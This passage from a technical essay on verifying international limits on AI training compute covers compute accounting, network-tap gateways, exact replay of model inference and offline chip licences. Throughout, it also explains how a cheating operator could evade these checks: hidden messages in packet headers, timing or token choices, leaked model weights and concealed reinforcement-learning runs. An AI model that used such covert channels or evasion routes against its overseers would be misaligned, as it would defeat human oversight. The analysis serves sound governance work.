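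Older chips are harder to trace. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia would ship 1.5 to 2 million H100s in 2024. If a later census missed 0.5% of 2 million, those 10,000 chips could together perform 10^26 FLOPs in nine and a half months. Inspectors would also have to watch worn-out chips being destroyed, since an owner could report working chips as scrap and move them elsewhere.

### Where each method is stronger

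The distributed count depends less on a complete list of machines than accounting does, because accounting leaves out the chip-hours of any missing machine. In the distributed count, if a machine without an interlock contributes to a job, its results arrive as unexplained outside data. If a machine breaks down, its count remains in the table of every accelerator that used its results.

However, the distributed count requires trustworthy hardware beside every accelerator, and one compromised interlock could erase the record of 10^26 operations. Interlocks accept the tables they receive from one another, so a Prover who controlled one could collect a finished model from the rest of the cluster, replace its table with an empty one and send the model on. Under accounting, a chip that falsified its certificate could misstate only its own hours. But accounting also requires trust in the register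 and the meters, and a separate check that the declared jobs ran, such as replaying samples of them.

Both methods have difficulty with reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a problem and learns from how well they turn out. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that their count may leave out failed attempts if no message about them is ever sent. A Prover could exploit this. Suppose 1,000 accelerators each spend 10^20 operations on attempts, and only the ten with useful results send anything to the machines that train the model. The model's table would show 10^21 operations, although the accelerators had performed 10^23. The other 990 could then restart with new session IDs.

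Accounting would include the chip-hours of all 1,000 attempts, but the Prover could declare them as ordinary inference. A classifier might well label them that way too, because making the attempts is inference. The Verifier would have to establish which model had learned from the attempts.

The methods count synthetic data, which one model writes for another to learn from, differently. If a model trained with 10^26 FLOPs writes textbooks for a small model inside the cluster, the small model's table includes the larger model's whole history and is over the ceiling from the start. Accounting would count only the chip-hours of the small model's own job. The authority would have to decide in advance which figure its rule refers to.

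Accounting is closer to practical use. Cloud companies already bill by the chip-hour, electricity meters exist, and Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could start counting chips immediately if they had access to data centres. A first version would have wide margins, and replaying jobs would require computers that both sides trusted, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". The distributed count is still a sketch and depends on interlocks that Petrie and Aarne leave largely to future development.

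If interlocks become available, an authority could also use them for accounting. It could add up the counts from every interlock, including counts from before each restart, and compare the total with the operations that had reached the declared models. The work of the 990 silent accelerators would then appear as 9.9 × 10^22 operations that the Prover had to explain.

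## Recording what enters and leaves the cluster

The distributed count and compute accounting both need evidence that covers every accelerator. The Verifier could rely less on that evidence by using network taps to record all traffic crossing the cluster's boundary, especially outgoing traffic that could carry a finished model.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) proposed "digital perimeters", which would commit the Prover to a fixed record of a cluster's traffic. Cankaya and colleagues have since designed the Secure Gateway Device to produce such a record. The device exists only as a design and a partial software simulation.

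### A packet's path through the gateway

Data crosses a network in packets. Each packet has a payload, which is the content, and headers, which hold addresses and other delivery details. Traffic from the internet normally arrives encrypted, and a server at the edge of the data centre decrypts it. The gateway sits between that server and the AI machines, so it handles readable traffic in both directions. Suppose a chatbot is replying to a user:

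1. An AI server puts the next piece of the reply into a packet and sends it towards the edge.
2. In the gateway, a component called an active warden overwrites every header field that the sender was free to choose.
3. The warden holds the packet for a moment and releases it on a fixed schedule.
4. A hash processor computes one hash from the payloads of a group of packets.
5. The hash travels to the Verifier along a separate optical fibre.
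6. The packet continues to the edge, where the server encrypts it again and sends it to the user.

The warden cleans the headers because the Prover could hide messages in them. For example, a computer chooses a port number for each connection it opens. Choosing between two numbers conveys one bit, and at 1,000 connections a second this adds up to about 10 megabytes a day. The timing of packets can also carry a message, which is why the schedule is fixed.

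Some of the free fields have to be unpredictable, so the warden can't fill them all with zeros. An outsider who could guess the sequence numbers that keep packets in order, for example, could hijack a connection. The Prover's device and the Verifier's device therefore generate random values together. Each commits to a number before learning the other's, then both reveal their numbers and combine them, so neither can control the result. The warden uses the values in a fixed order, which lets both sides check that it used the right ones.

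The Verifier relies on the hash processor, but the processor reads the Prover's confidential data, so the Prover needs assurance that it sends out only hashes. An optical splitter, which divides the light from one fibre between two others, gives the Prover a copy of everything on the Verifier's line. The Prover recomputes the hashes and checks that they match the copy. It also controls a device that resends the hashes on its own schedule, in case the processor hides signals in their timing. A second splitter lets the Verifier's equipment check that the Prover's device has not altered the hashes.

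With this arrangement, the two sides never have to trust the same chip. Cankaya notes in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), that nuclear arms control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that rival states could both trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. A splitter is much easier to inspect. The simplest kind is two glass fibres fused together, which an inspector can examine under a microscope.

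The gateway must also be the only way out. Guards would have to watch what people carry in and out, and sensors and filters would have to limit signals sent by radio or through the power lines. Cankaya thinks keeping such leaks below a few kilobits a second is much more realistic than eliminating them. At one kilobit a second, a model with 72 billion parameters (144 gigabytes) would take about 37 years to leak. A hidden job could still succeed if its result were very short, such as the answer to a single question.

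### What each side keeps

The Verifier receives hashes and notes. It can't reverse a hash, but it could guess the content, hash the guess and look for a match. If each hash covered a single token, there would be only about 200,000 possibilities. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that one specialised chip could find any meaningful sequence of fewer than seven tokens within a month. Hashing 100 packets together would make guessing impractical.

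The Prover has to keep the data behind every hash, because the Verifier may ask for any of it later. If 100,000 GPUs each produce 2,000 tokens a second and send every token separately, in a standard wrapper of about 200 bytes, the outgoing traffic is 40 gigabytes a second, or 1.26 billion gigabytes a year. Storing a year of traffic would take 45,000 disks of 28 terabytes each. These would cost about €22.5 million, which Cankaya and colleagues put at less than 1 per cent of the cost of such a data centre. The estimate is deliberately high, since the Prover could store only the tokens and regenerate the wrappers.

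The Prover also needs an index that links hashes to jobs. For example, if each hash covers 150 packets and two consecutive replies take up 120 and 70 packets, the first hash covers all of the first reply and 30 packets of the second. To answer a challenge to that hash, the Prover must produce both replies and the requests that led to them. If the internal traffic is encrypted, the gateway hashes the encrypted packets, so the Prover must also keep the keys.

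### How many records to check

The Verifier picks hashes at random and challenges the Prover to produce the data behind them. Computers that the Verifier trusts then check that the data matches the hashes, rerun the declared job and compare the results.

Suppose a fraction p of the records are false. A record picked at random is honest with probability 1 − p, and k records picked independently are all honest with probability (1 − p)^k. The Verifier therefore finds at least one false record with probability

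1 − (1 − p)^k

If 0.1 per cent of records are false and the Verifier checks 3,200, the chance of finding at least one false record is about 96 per cent, because the chance of missing them all is 0.999^3,200, or about 0.04. This chance does not depend on the total number of records, so 3,200 checks work as well for a cluster ten times the size. The Prover cannot prepare for the checks because it has already committed to every record.

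However, the formula limits only the share of false records, and even a tiny share of a large cluster's traffic can contain a model. Suppose the Prover disguises the 144-gigabyte model as chatbot replies. A token can carry about 17 bits, so the model would take nearly 70 billion tokens, or about 0.001 per cent of what the 100,000 GPUs send in a year. If the Verifier checked 3,200 records once a year, it would have only a 3 per cent chance of finding a false reply. With 3,200 checks every day, the chance over the year would be above 99.99 per cent.

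Daily checks on that scale would take little compute. Cankaya (2026) estimates in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* that rerunning 3,200 requests of average length on a large model takes about 3.8 × 10^18 operations. At the speed assumed in earlier examples, one H100 would finish in less than three hours.

### Why a rerun may not match

All these figures assume that rerunning a request can show whether its record is true. This is difficult because the same model can produce slightly different numbers each time it runs the same request.

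Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions can change the total. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in the 16-bit format common in AI, with the numbers 65,504, −65,504 and 1. Adding the first two gives 0, and then adding 1 gives 1. But if the computer adds the last two first, it gets −65,503, which the format cannot represent exactly. The computer rounds this to −65,504, so the total is 0.

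A GPU splits each long sum into many parts and combines them in an order that depends on the chip's design, the software version and the batch size (the number of requests it processes together). In another test by Badash and colleagues, the same short multiplication gave 0 on one Nvidia GPU, the L40S, and 0.0020 on another, the A100. A difference this small can occasionally change which token the model picks, and every later token may then change too. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which 1,000 identical requests to one model produced 80 different replies.

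If a Verifier accepted approximate matches, the Prover could encode a hidden message by choosing among the tokens that would pass the check. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that about 0.1 bits per token would get past the best statistical checks. A cluster of 200,000 busy GPUs could then leak 40 megabits a second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Checking more records would not help, because each would pass. *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification* (2026) makes a similar argument about AI workflows whose results vary from run to run.

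### Approximate replay

Karvonen and colleagues reduce the tolerance by fixing the random numbers. A language model gives every possible next token a score, and the software uses random numbers to choose among the high-scoring tokens. If the Prover and the Verifier start from the same random seed, the choice is almost fully determined. In their tests, more than 98 per cent of tokens matched exactly, and the mismatched ones usually had only two or three plausible alternatives.

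The Verifier measures how far each mismatch falls from the expected choice and averages the results over many tokens. After 300 tokens, this average separated an honest provider almost perfectly from one that had compressed the model's weights to four bits to save money. Smaller changes were harder to detect. For one model, the method did not reliably detect a slight increase in the randomness setting when the honest comparison group included two types of GPU.

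The Prover could also supply compressed fingerprints of the model's internal calculations, which exposed the four-bit model after two tokens. But these fingerprints do not show how the Prover chose the text. The Prover could write anything, run it through the declared model and submit valid fingerprints, so the fingerprints are a poor defence against hidden messages unless the Verifier also checks the choice of tokens.

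### Exact replay

Exact matching would remove the tolerance altogether. Cankaya tested two widely used programs for running language models and found that most of the apparent randomness was predictable. The outputs were identical to the last bit when five things stayed the same:

- the model of GPU
- the exact weights
- the way the job was split across GPUs
- the software versions
- the batch size

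This held even for A100 cards at different cloud companies. The exceptions were some compressed models whose software let parallel parts of a calculation add to a total in whatever order they finished. Of the five conditions, only the batch size normally changes while the system is running, so the Prover would have to log one number at each step.

The Verifier doesn't need the same hardware. Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary CPUs that imitates each GPU's rounding. In one test on part of a small language model, Qwen3 4B, it reproduced all 71 million intermediate values exactly. *Hawkeye* does the same for matrix multiplication alone, and matched Nvidia GPUs from three generations on 4,096 by 4,096 matrices.

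Imitating the rounding on CPUs is slow, but sampling keeps the amount of computation manageable. Cankaya estimates that the 3,200 daily checks would need about 30 server CPUs, including a tenfold allowance for the extra work of imitation. Ten times as many checks on much longer texts would need thousands of CPUs.

These results are strong evidence for inference on Nvidia hardware with public software. Training is harder. Cankaya tested only inference and notes that common training software adds results in an unpredictable order at several points, though deterministic alternatives exist. *Hawkeye* covers the multiplications used in training but not the rest of a training run.

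Each training step also starts from the weights that the previous step produced. If a step takes 16,384 accelerators one second, 64 equally efficient accelerators could repeat it in a little over four minutes. But if the Prover saved the weights only every 1,000 steps, those 64 accelerators would need about three days to repeat all 1,000 steps between two saves.

### Taps at the edge, between servers and at the chip

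A tap at the edge of the cluster doesn't record traffic that stays inside. Taps placed deeper in the cluster would record more, but they would have to handle much more data.

| Position | What the tap records | Time to fill a 1 TB disk | Installation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge of the data centre | Requests, replies, files and commands | About 25 seconds for the replies of all 100,000 GPUs | Easiest, with few links and existing equipment |
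| Between servers | Partial results, including the exchanges typical of training | About 10 seconds at one 800-gigabit network card | Many fast links, probably with random sampling |
| At the chip | Exchanges within a server or rack, and possibly memory traffic | About 1 second on an H100's NVLink, or 0.3 seconds for its memory | Hardest, with a device beside every chip |

Stock exchanges already record trades with equipment similar to edge taps. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya estimates that edge taps would add less than 0.01 per cent to the upfront cost of a data centre. The estimate depends on how much other traffic crosses the edge, which outsiders do not know. Under the worst-case figures above, the Prover's disks would cost far more than the taps.

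Internal traffic is also harder to interpret because it consists mostly of grids of numbers that mean little unless the Verifier knows which text the machines were processing. For inference, the system overview therefore suggests drawing the boundary around pods of a few hundred accelerators. All the fastest traffic would stay inside the pod, and the tap would record the requests and replies. For training, the boundary might have to surround the whole cluster. Otherwise, the Verifier would need to sample the links between servers, ideally with splitters so that the Prover could not tell which links the Verifier was recording. Engineers have not yet established whether splitters work reliably at the speeds of the newest links.

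Bandwidth limits would be simpler to install than taps, which MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* describes as a similar but more involved approach. The paper also reports experiments in which bandwidth limits distinguished training from inference. But a limit only makes some kinds of work impractical, while a record of the traffic lets the Verifier check later what the machines did. The record is worth the extra trouble if the rule concerns which model ran or what people used it for.

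### An audit room inside the data centre

Someone has to rerun the challenged jobs, which means handling the Prover's weights and its customers' data. Cankaya's system overview proposes doing this work in a sealed machine room inside the Prover's data centre, so that confidential data never leaves the site. The room might need only three racks.

The room would contain at least three small clusters with different hardware and software. The Prover trusts one, the Verifier trusts another and a third party trusts the last. The Verifier sends in the hashes it wants to challenge over a one-way link, and the Prover supplies the matching data. Splitters deliver the same inputs to all three clusters. Each cluster checks the data against the hashes, reruns the job and tests whether it complied with the rules. The room releases a verdict only if all three agree, and both sides receive a copy. The verdict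 could be as short as a list of the hashes that failed.

Fast AI chips are too complex for either side to secure fully, so each cluster would divide the work between an ordinary accelerator and a small, simple computer. The small computer would hold the Prover's claimed result and send the accelerator only the inputs. It would then compare the accelerator's result with the claimed one. A compromised accelerator could not simply copy the claimed result, because it would never receive it.

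Operators might object that exact replay would slow down all their work, lawful or not. Every layer of software has to be reproducible, from the maths libraries to the company's own code, because a single unpredictable component stops the replay from matching the original run. Any update can change the results, so the Verifier would need a copy of every version. If compliance meant giving up fast software, companies would have a reason to move their work to unmonitored machines.

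Cankaya answers that if the Prover's software already gives repeatable results, the Prover need not change it and only has to log the conditions. Some earlier software that forced results to be the same at every batch size lost about 20 per cent of its speed, but the makers of the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4 claim to have achieved this with minimal loss. They also prefer deterministic software for training, because it makes runs more stable and easier to reproduce. This largely answers the objection for inference, but it is less convincing for training, where nobody has yet shown exact replay of a full run. Every software version would also still have to be preserved and rechecked.

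False alarms may be a harder problem. A mismatch could come from cheating, a faulty chip or a mistake in the audit software. As with machines missing from a joint attestation, the Verifier could neither ignore every alarm nor treat each one as a violation. The system overview calls for tests to find the usual causes of false alarms and for an agreed procedure to investigate them, but does not specify the procedure.

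Its fallback would replace the audit room with zero-knowledge proofs, which let the Prover show mathematically that a calculation was correct without revealing the data. One existing system takes about 13 minutes on an A100 to prove one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model. Cankaya estimates that 100 GPUs could produce about 11,000 such proofs a day. If all of them passed, the Verifier could be 95 per cent confident that less than 0.028 per cent of requests were misreported. But these proofs do not yet reproduce a GPU's exact rounding, so the problem of tolerance would remain.

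The engineering firm Amodo is building a pilot that combines network taps with the DiFR method on a rack of Nvidia H200s, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*.

### When the gateway fails

Forcing all traffic through one boundary makes the cluster much easier to verify, but also creates a new way for it to fail. If a single gateway served 100,000 accelerators, its failure would cut them all off. A chatbot service would stop at once. A training run with its data already inside might continue, but its operators could no longer control it from outside.

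Cankaya and colleagues think the work would probably be divided among many processors, perhaps one for each pod of several thousand accelerators, because a single device would need too much memory to track every connection. Dividing the work would also limit the damage from a breakdown. With 25 pods of 4,000 accelerators, the failure of one pod's gateway would cut off 4 per cent of the cluster. However, the Verifier and the Prover would have more devices to inspect, and a faulty update could still stop every device at once.

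The effect of a fault also depends on whether the device copies traffic or rewrites it. A splitter copies traffic and needs no power. If the recording equipment behind it fails, packets keep flowing but the record has gaps. The Verifier could guard against these gaps by connecting two independent recorders. If only the line to the Verifier fails, a recorder could sign its hashes and store them until the line works again.

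An active warden, by contrast, receives every packet and sends out a new version, so nothing gets through when it stops. A spare could take over, but it would need an up-to-date copy of the warden's tables, which link the original port and sequence numbers to their replacements. Without those tables, it could not translate the packets of existing connections, and users would have to reconnect.

Bypassing a broken warden with a cable could restore service faster, but if the cable were unmonitored, the 144-gigabyte model could leave through it in under four seconds at 40 gigabytes a second. A splitter on the bypass would be a reasonable compromise for short outages. The Verifier would still get hashes of everything that left, and the Prover could hide messages only in the headers and timing that the warden normally cleans.

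## Turning evidence into enforcement

An audit may find that some of a cluster's replies could not have come from the declared model, but the cluster keeps running until somebody acts on that finding. An authority has six main ways to respond, ranging from leaving the machines alone to destroying them.

| Response | When it takes effect | How the authority undoes a mistake | Harm from a false alarm |
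|---|---|---|---|
| Report the breach and penalise it later | Months or years later | Repays the fine | Legal costs and a damaged reputation |
| Refuse a certificate for the model | When the job ends | Issues the certificate late | A delayed release |
| Refuse to form a cluster | At the next start or repair | Approves the next request | Idle chips in the meantime |
| Let a licence expire | Hours to months later, depending on the licence | Issues a new licence | None before the expiry date, then a full stop |
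| Slow the chips down | At once, if a device beside the chip controls its speed | Restores full speed | Part of the cluster's output |
| Disable the chips permanently | At once | Cannot undo it | The chips and every job on them |

The two mildest responses, fining the Prover and refusing it a certificate, leave its computing power intact, so they work only if it has something else to lose. A company may fear a fine, but a state that has decided to break a treaty probably won't. Refusing a certificate works if others require one, for instance because the law forbids cloud companies to host uncertified models. Even then, the Prover keeps the model and can use it in private.

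The FlexHEG enclosure is at the other extreme and would permanently disable an accelerator if someone broke in. At $30,000 each, 16,384 accelerators cost about $490 million. If each one's tamper sensor went off by mistake once a century on average, the company would lose about 164 accelerators a year, worth $4.9 million. Petrie and Aarne therefore list a low false-positive rate among their design goals.

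An expiring licence can stop a machine without damaging it, and the authority doesn't have to reach the machine to stop it.

### How offline licensing works

Under offline licensing, a chip runs at full capacity only while it holds an unexpired signed licence, which can be delivered by any channel. Kulp and colleagues at RAND proposed this for AI chips in January 2024. So did *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security, a US think tank. O'Gara and colleagues point to a commercial precedent, Intel On Demand, under which customers buy licences to unlock some functions of their processors.

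Kulp and colleagues divide the scheme into the licence, a meter that measures use, and a throttling action that limits the chip when the allowance runs out. Petrie (2024) gives the fullest design in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*. Each licence is a small file with a device ID, a licence ID, an allowance of clock cycles and the authority's signature. A clock cycle is one tick of the signal that paces a chip's circuits. Petrie's example allows 10^15 cycles, which would last 6.8 days on a chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second.

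The chip handles a licence in six steps:

1. After secure boot, it looks in its memory for a licence. If it finds none, it asks for one and refuses to compute.
2. It checks that the device ID in the licence matches its own, so that an owner cannot use one licence on thousands of chips.
3. It checks that the licence ID is higher than any it has used before, so that the owner cannot use the same licence twice.
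4. It checks the signature against the authority's public key, which is part of the firmware that the manufacturer has signed.
5. It permanently records the licence ID, adds the allowance to its meter and starts work.
6. The meter counts down with every cycle. At zero, the chip halts and returns to the first step.

A cluster doesn't need an internet connection to receive licences. The owner of an air-gapped cluster can collect the chips' IDs and email them to the authority from another computer. The authority decides whether the owner may use the chips and signs the licences, and someone carries the files into the building. The courier needn't be trustworthy, because any change to a file would invalidate its signature. Petrie suggests that manufacturers could distribute licences from their existing servers, but that they should not decide who gets them, since they have a commercial interest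 in the decision.

The checks depend on the firmware that performs them. An owner could try to load an older version that the manufacturer signed before licensing existed. To prevent this, the chip stores a minimum version number that can only go up, and refuses any firmware below it. But a chip can keep running a flawed release indefinitely if its minimum has not moved past that release. The authority could therefore renew licences only for chips whose attestation reports show a recent enough minimum. CNAS proposes a hardened security module that would itself block any chip that has outdated firmware or lacks a current licence where the rules require one.

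Petrie estimated that engineers could develop a robust firmware version in about six months and deploy it within a year, including on chips already sold. Nvidia's documentation implies that the H100 has the necessary features, although it does not specify how much secure memory is free to record used licences. A firmware update would not protect the chip against physical attacks, but an attacker would have to repeat one reliably on thousands of chips.

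### Cycles, dates and stored licences

A meter could instead measure energy, operations, NVLink traffic or many other things. Petrie chose cycles because every AI chip can count them and they roughly track how long the chip has been in use. Several meters would be harder to spoof than one. If their readings disagreed, the chip could discard its remaining allowance, which is a far milder response to suspected tampering than destroying itself.

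An idle chip uses no cycles, however, so its licence does not expire. An owner who expected the authority to stop issuing licences could stockpile them. With four unused licences per chip, each good for 30 days of running, the 16,384 accelerators in the earlier example could run for 120 days after the authority stopped, and perform 6.8 × 10^25 FLOPs. Petrie proposes that the authority demand attestation that the owner has used the old licences before it issues new ones.

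An expiry date would be a more thorough remedy, since stored licences would eventually stop working. But the chip would then need a clock that the owner can't stop or set back, even while the power is off. Alternatively, the chip could generate a random number, as in attestation, and accept only a licence that contains it. Nobody could obtain such a licence before the chip generated the number. Data would then have to leave the building as well as enter it, though.

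Memory can also limit how short licences can be. The safest place to record used licences is in fuses, which nobody can reset, but Petrie guesses that a chip may have only tens or hundreds of spare ones. If each licence burns one fuse, a chip with 100 spare fuses that lasts five years can accept a new licence every 18 days on average. Daily licences would need about 1,800 fuses.

### Off-switches throughout the chip

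A firmware check is a single point of failure. An attacker who skips it, perhaps by disturbing the chip's voltage at the right moment, can use the whole chip without restriction. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes building thousands of separate checks into the silicon instead.

Each check is a small circuit called a security block. The block generates its own 128-bit random number, and the authority returns a signed licence for that number. The block verifies the signature and adds to its allowance, which falls by one with each operation it authorises. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops performing a simple task the chip depends on, such as adding numbers or sending data packets left or right. The chip then produces wrong results, so an attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the working circuits beside them.

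A block takes about 40,000 transistors, mostly to check signatures. Ten thousand blocks would use about 0.5 per cent of an H100's 80 billion transistors. The authority's public key is part of the circuit, so the main design has no secret for an attacker to extract. Petrie also suggests mixing several designs on one chip, including some that use no cryptography, so that one mathematical breakthrough would not let an attacker open every block.

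The design aims to stop a secret project with a billion dollars from unlocking 10,000 or more chips. Resisting a government that openly attacks the chips is a more ambitious goal. Ansari notes that the blocks are spread across the chip with no tamper-proof boundary around them. A guarantee processor in a sealed enclosure is easier to protect but becomes a single point of failure. Using the performance counters already on Nvidia's chips would cost least, but Ansari considers this the weakest option against a determined adversary, because firmware can access the counters and Nvidia designed them for debugging.

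Petrie's paper reports no prototype, and Ansari classifies on-chip metering, including this design, as still needing research and development. The circuits are standard, so the area estimate looks credible. Only argument supports the design's resistance to attack until someone builds a chip and tries to break it.

The random numbers could also let the Prover leak a model. Petrie puts the outgoing data at about 10 kilobytes per chip, which is consistent with several hundred blocks. With 10,000 blocks, each chip would send 160 kilobytes, and 16,384 chips would send 2.6 gigabytes at every renewal. Encrypted data looks just like random numbers, so the network taps at the edge of the cluster could not detect whether the Prover had replaced some of the numbers with encrypted pieces of a model. With daily renewals, a 144-gigabyte model would fit into 55 days of requests. The chips whose numbers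 were replaced would get no valid licences, but the Prover could request them again if the authority accepted repeat requests.

### How long a licence should last

A longer licence protects an honest operator from failures at the authority, but it also gives a violator more time to keep computing after being caught. Suppose licences last 30 days and the operator renews them every week. If an outage begins just before a renewal, each chip can run for another 23 days. If the authority discovers a violation just after a renewal and refuses the next one, the violator can continue for 30 days. On 16,384 chips at 4 × 10^14 FLOPs a second each, that is enough time for 1.7 × 10^25 FLOPs.

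If a licence lasts for time L and the operator renews it at intervals of R, the licence will outlast any outage of up to L − R, but a violator can continue for up to L.

| Licence length | Renewed every | Outage an honest cluster will survive | Longest run after a refusal | FLOPs in that time on 16,384 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 6 hours | 18 hours | 1 day | 5.7 × 10^23 |
| 30 days | 7 days | 23 days | 30 days | 1.7 × 10^25 |
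| 90 days | 7 days | 83 days | 90 days | 5.1 × 10^25 |

Renewing more often helps an honest operator a little, since with daily renewals a 30-day licence covers an outage of 29 days. It never helps against a violator, who can also keep operating for the time left on the licence.

After the authority refuses to renew a licence, a violator can still use 0.6 per cent of a 10^26 FLOP ceiling with a one-day licence, 17 per cent with a 30-day licence and about half with a 90-day licence. These figures exclude the time the authority needs to find the violation. If that takes 60 days, a violator with 30-day licences gets 90 days in all. One-day licences would reduce this to 61 days, about a third less, but would also cut the longest outage that honest operators could survive from 23 days to 18 hours. Very short licences therefore gain too little to justify the added risk to honest operators unless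 the evidence also arrives quickly.

The right licence length also depends on the size of the cluster. A cluster of 100,000 chips can perform 1.04 × 10^26 FLOPs in 30 days, so a single 30-day licence would let it exceed the ceiling. If a violator is to perform no more than 5 per cent of the ceiling after a refusal, licences could last 8.8 days on 16,384 chips but only about 35 hours on 100,000. The largest operators would therefore have the least protection from outages, even though their outages would affect the most people.

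These outage figures assume that a chip keeps its allowance. In both of Petrie's designs, a chip loses its remaining allowance when the power goes off. The firmware version can then load another stored licence, but an embedded security block cannot, because it restarts with a new random number and an allowance of zero. If each server lost power once every 60 days on average, about a third of them would have stopped by the 23rd day of an outage, and a power cut at the site would stop them all. The distributed count described earlier would make this worse, because it starts by switching off every accelerator before a job. Petrie proposes licences valid for days and emergency channels for renewing them, such as satellite links or couriers with storage devices.

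### Stopping, continuing and slowing down

A fail-open system lets machines keep running when they can't reach the authority, and a fail-closed system stops them. A licence combines the two, because the chip keeps running through an outage until the licence expires and then stops.

Petrie wants chips to stop unless an authority keeps renewing their permission to run, because the authority can't reliably send an "off" signal to a chip in an unknown, shielded place with no internet connection. A system that always failed open, letting chips keep running when they lost contact, would disrupt honest operators less, but a violator could defeat it by unplugging a cable. Since a chip can't tell an outage from a refusal, it has to stop in both cases. If the authority breaks down for long enough, every compliant cluster stops.

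Chips could instead slow to, say, a tenth of their normal speed when their licences expire. A company that answers users' requests could then keep serving its most important customers. A violator with 16,384 chips that had already used its last 30 days at full speed would need another four years to reach 10^26 FLOPs. But a violator with 100,000 chips could perform 10^26 FLOPs at the reduced speed in about 290 days. The authority could set a second date after which the chips stopped completely, which would give it months to repair a fault or resolve a dispute.

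O'Gara and colleagues note that throttling may also limit one capability and leave the others alone. For example, an expired licence could trigger only the limit described earlier on bandwidth between groups of chips, which hinders training far more than inference. This seems the best fallback for a rule about training, though DiLoCo and similar methods would weaken it.

### Visibility without a veto

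Some governments would refuse to let a rival switch off their computers, whatever the length of the licence. Baker and colleagues urge caution with verification mechanisms that also serve as enforcement tools, and suggest that several parties should have to approve any enforcement action. In a variant of their licensing idea, the Prover designates some of its own chips to issue the licences and the Verifier watches them do it, which removes the foreign veto.

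Each accelerator must still renew its licence regularly, so it can't keep running without appearing in the record the Verifier sees. But the Verifier can't stop an accelerator by withholding a signature. If the Verifier's equipment fails, its record has a gap, but the cluster is unaffected. This strengthens the case for short licences. With one-day licences, no accelerator could run unseen for more than a day, and the Prover could protect itself from breakdowns by keeping several issuing chips.

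The Verifier would need good evidence that no other chip held the issuing key, because a secret copy could license machines without leaving a record. A Prover who no longer cared about the agreement could also expel the Verifier and keep issuing licences. The Verifier would learn of this within a day, but any response would have to come from outside the cluster, such as sanctions or the Verifier's withdrawal from the agreement. This may be enough for two rival states, since each mainly wants early warning that the other has started to cheat, but it would do little against a smuggler, who isn't party to any agreement.

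### From a finding to particular machines

An authority refuses licences to individual devices, but much of the evidence about a cluster does not identify devices. A failed replay, for example, identifies only a hash of some traffic. The Prover's index links the hash to a job, and a job certificate or a dated log of the cluster's members links the job to accelerators. The authority needs both links before it can look up the accelerators' device IDs and decline to renew their licences.

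The Prover writes the index and perhaps the log too, so it could list only a few old chips to protect the rest. The size of the job allows a partial check on that list. A job that performed 10^25 FLOPs in 30 days needed at least 3,858 chips, even if each ran at its full 10^15 FLOPs a second throughout, so a list of 2,000 must be incomplete. Because few jobs come close to full speed, a list of 4,000 might be incomplete too.

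A discrepancy in compute accounting is harder to trace to particular chips. The unexplained 5 per cent in the earlier example could come from 5,000 chips that worked secretly all year, or from all 100,000 working secretly for 72 minutes a day. A power meter for the whole building does not show which. The authority could stop all 100,000 chips, but that would punish the whole site for what might be a bookkeeping error.

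A more proportionate response would be to shorten the site's next licences, say from 30 days to three, and make each renewal depend on better evidence. Petrie and Aarne suggest a similar condition for ordinary renewals, which would be granted only after auditors have received proof that the accelerators followed the rules. The shorter, conditional licences would give the Prover a strong reason to find the missing records, and the authority could restore the longer licences if the explanation holds up. Until then, the shorter licences would leave the site more exposed to outages.

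By the time the authority has a list of the chips used for a forbidden job, the job may have been finished for weeks. The operator may have rented the machines to new customers, while the violator continues from a saved copy of the model on other hardware. Refusing licences to the original chips would then hurt the new customers without stopping the violator. Petrie proposes, as future work, licences that permit computation only with particular model weights or approved workloads. With these, an authority could refuse to license the model on any hardware, provided that the chips could recognise it after the Prover had altered or disguised it.

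Even during the violation, some of the chips may be running other jobs. Suppose the forbidden job uses four of the eight GPUs in each of 2,048 servers. If each GPU has its own licence, the authority can stop only the 8,192 GPUs involved. If a licence covers a whole server, the authority has to stop all 16,384, including the half doing unrelated work. Several customers can also share a single GPU. Promwad's *Designing the Hardware Off-Switch for AI Accelerators*, a blog post by an engineering company, suggests that an off-switch could stop one partition of a chip and leave the others running. A licence tied to the device ID, as in Petrie's firmware design, can't single out a partition.

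When the authority has to stop shared machines, the operator can use the time left on their licences to move other customers' jobs elsewhere. Thirty days would usually be enough if the operator had spare machines, but one day often would not. The violator can also use that time to finish its own job.

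## How a central enforcement point fails

An authority can stop a cluster by refusing a licence only if the cluster's machines depend on something the authority controls, such as a server that answers requests or a secret key that signs licences. That server or key is then a single point of control. Every machine that depends on it is affected if it stops working, if an attacker takes it over, or if its rightful holder uses it for purposes that nobody agreed to. A precaution against one of these failures can make another more likely. For example, copying the signing key to a second server helps protect against a breakdown but gives attackers a second place to steal it from.

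### Outage

On 12 June 2025, a fault in a single authorisation service, Service Control, disrupted dozens of Google products worldwide for about three hours. Service Control checks that each request from customers' software is authorised and within quota. *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a notice from Google customer Ventrata, reproduces Google's full incident report.

Two weeks earlier, engineers had added code for extra quota checks, releasing it region by region to catch any problem early. But the faulty part ran only when a certain kind of policy arrived, and none arrived during the release. On 12 June, an automated update added a policy with some fields left blank. Quotas apply worldwide, so the system copied the policy to every region within seconds. In each region, the new code failed on the blank fields, and Service Control crashed, restarted and crashed again.

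The single point of failure was the code and data that all the Service Control servers shared. Google had spread those servers over many regions, so no single broken machine could have caused the outage.

Engineers found the cause within 10 minutes and turned off the faulty check everywhere within 40. Smaller regions recovered first. In one of the largest, the restarting servers overloaded a database by all reading from it at once, and recovery took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes. The outage also took down the page where Google announces outages, so customers waited about an hour for the first notice.

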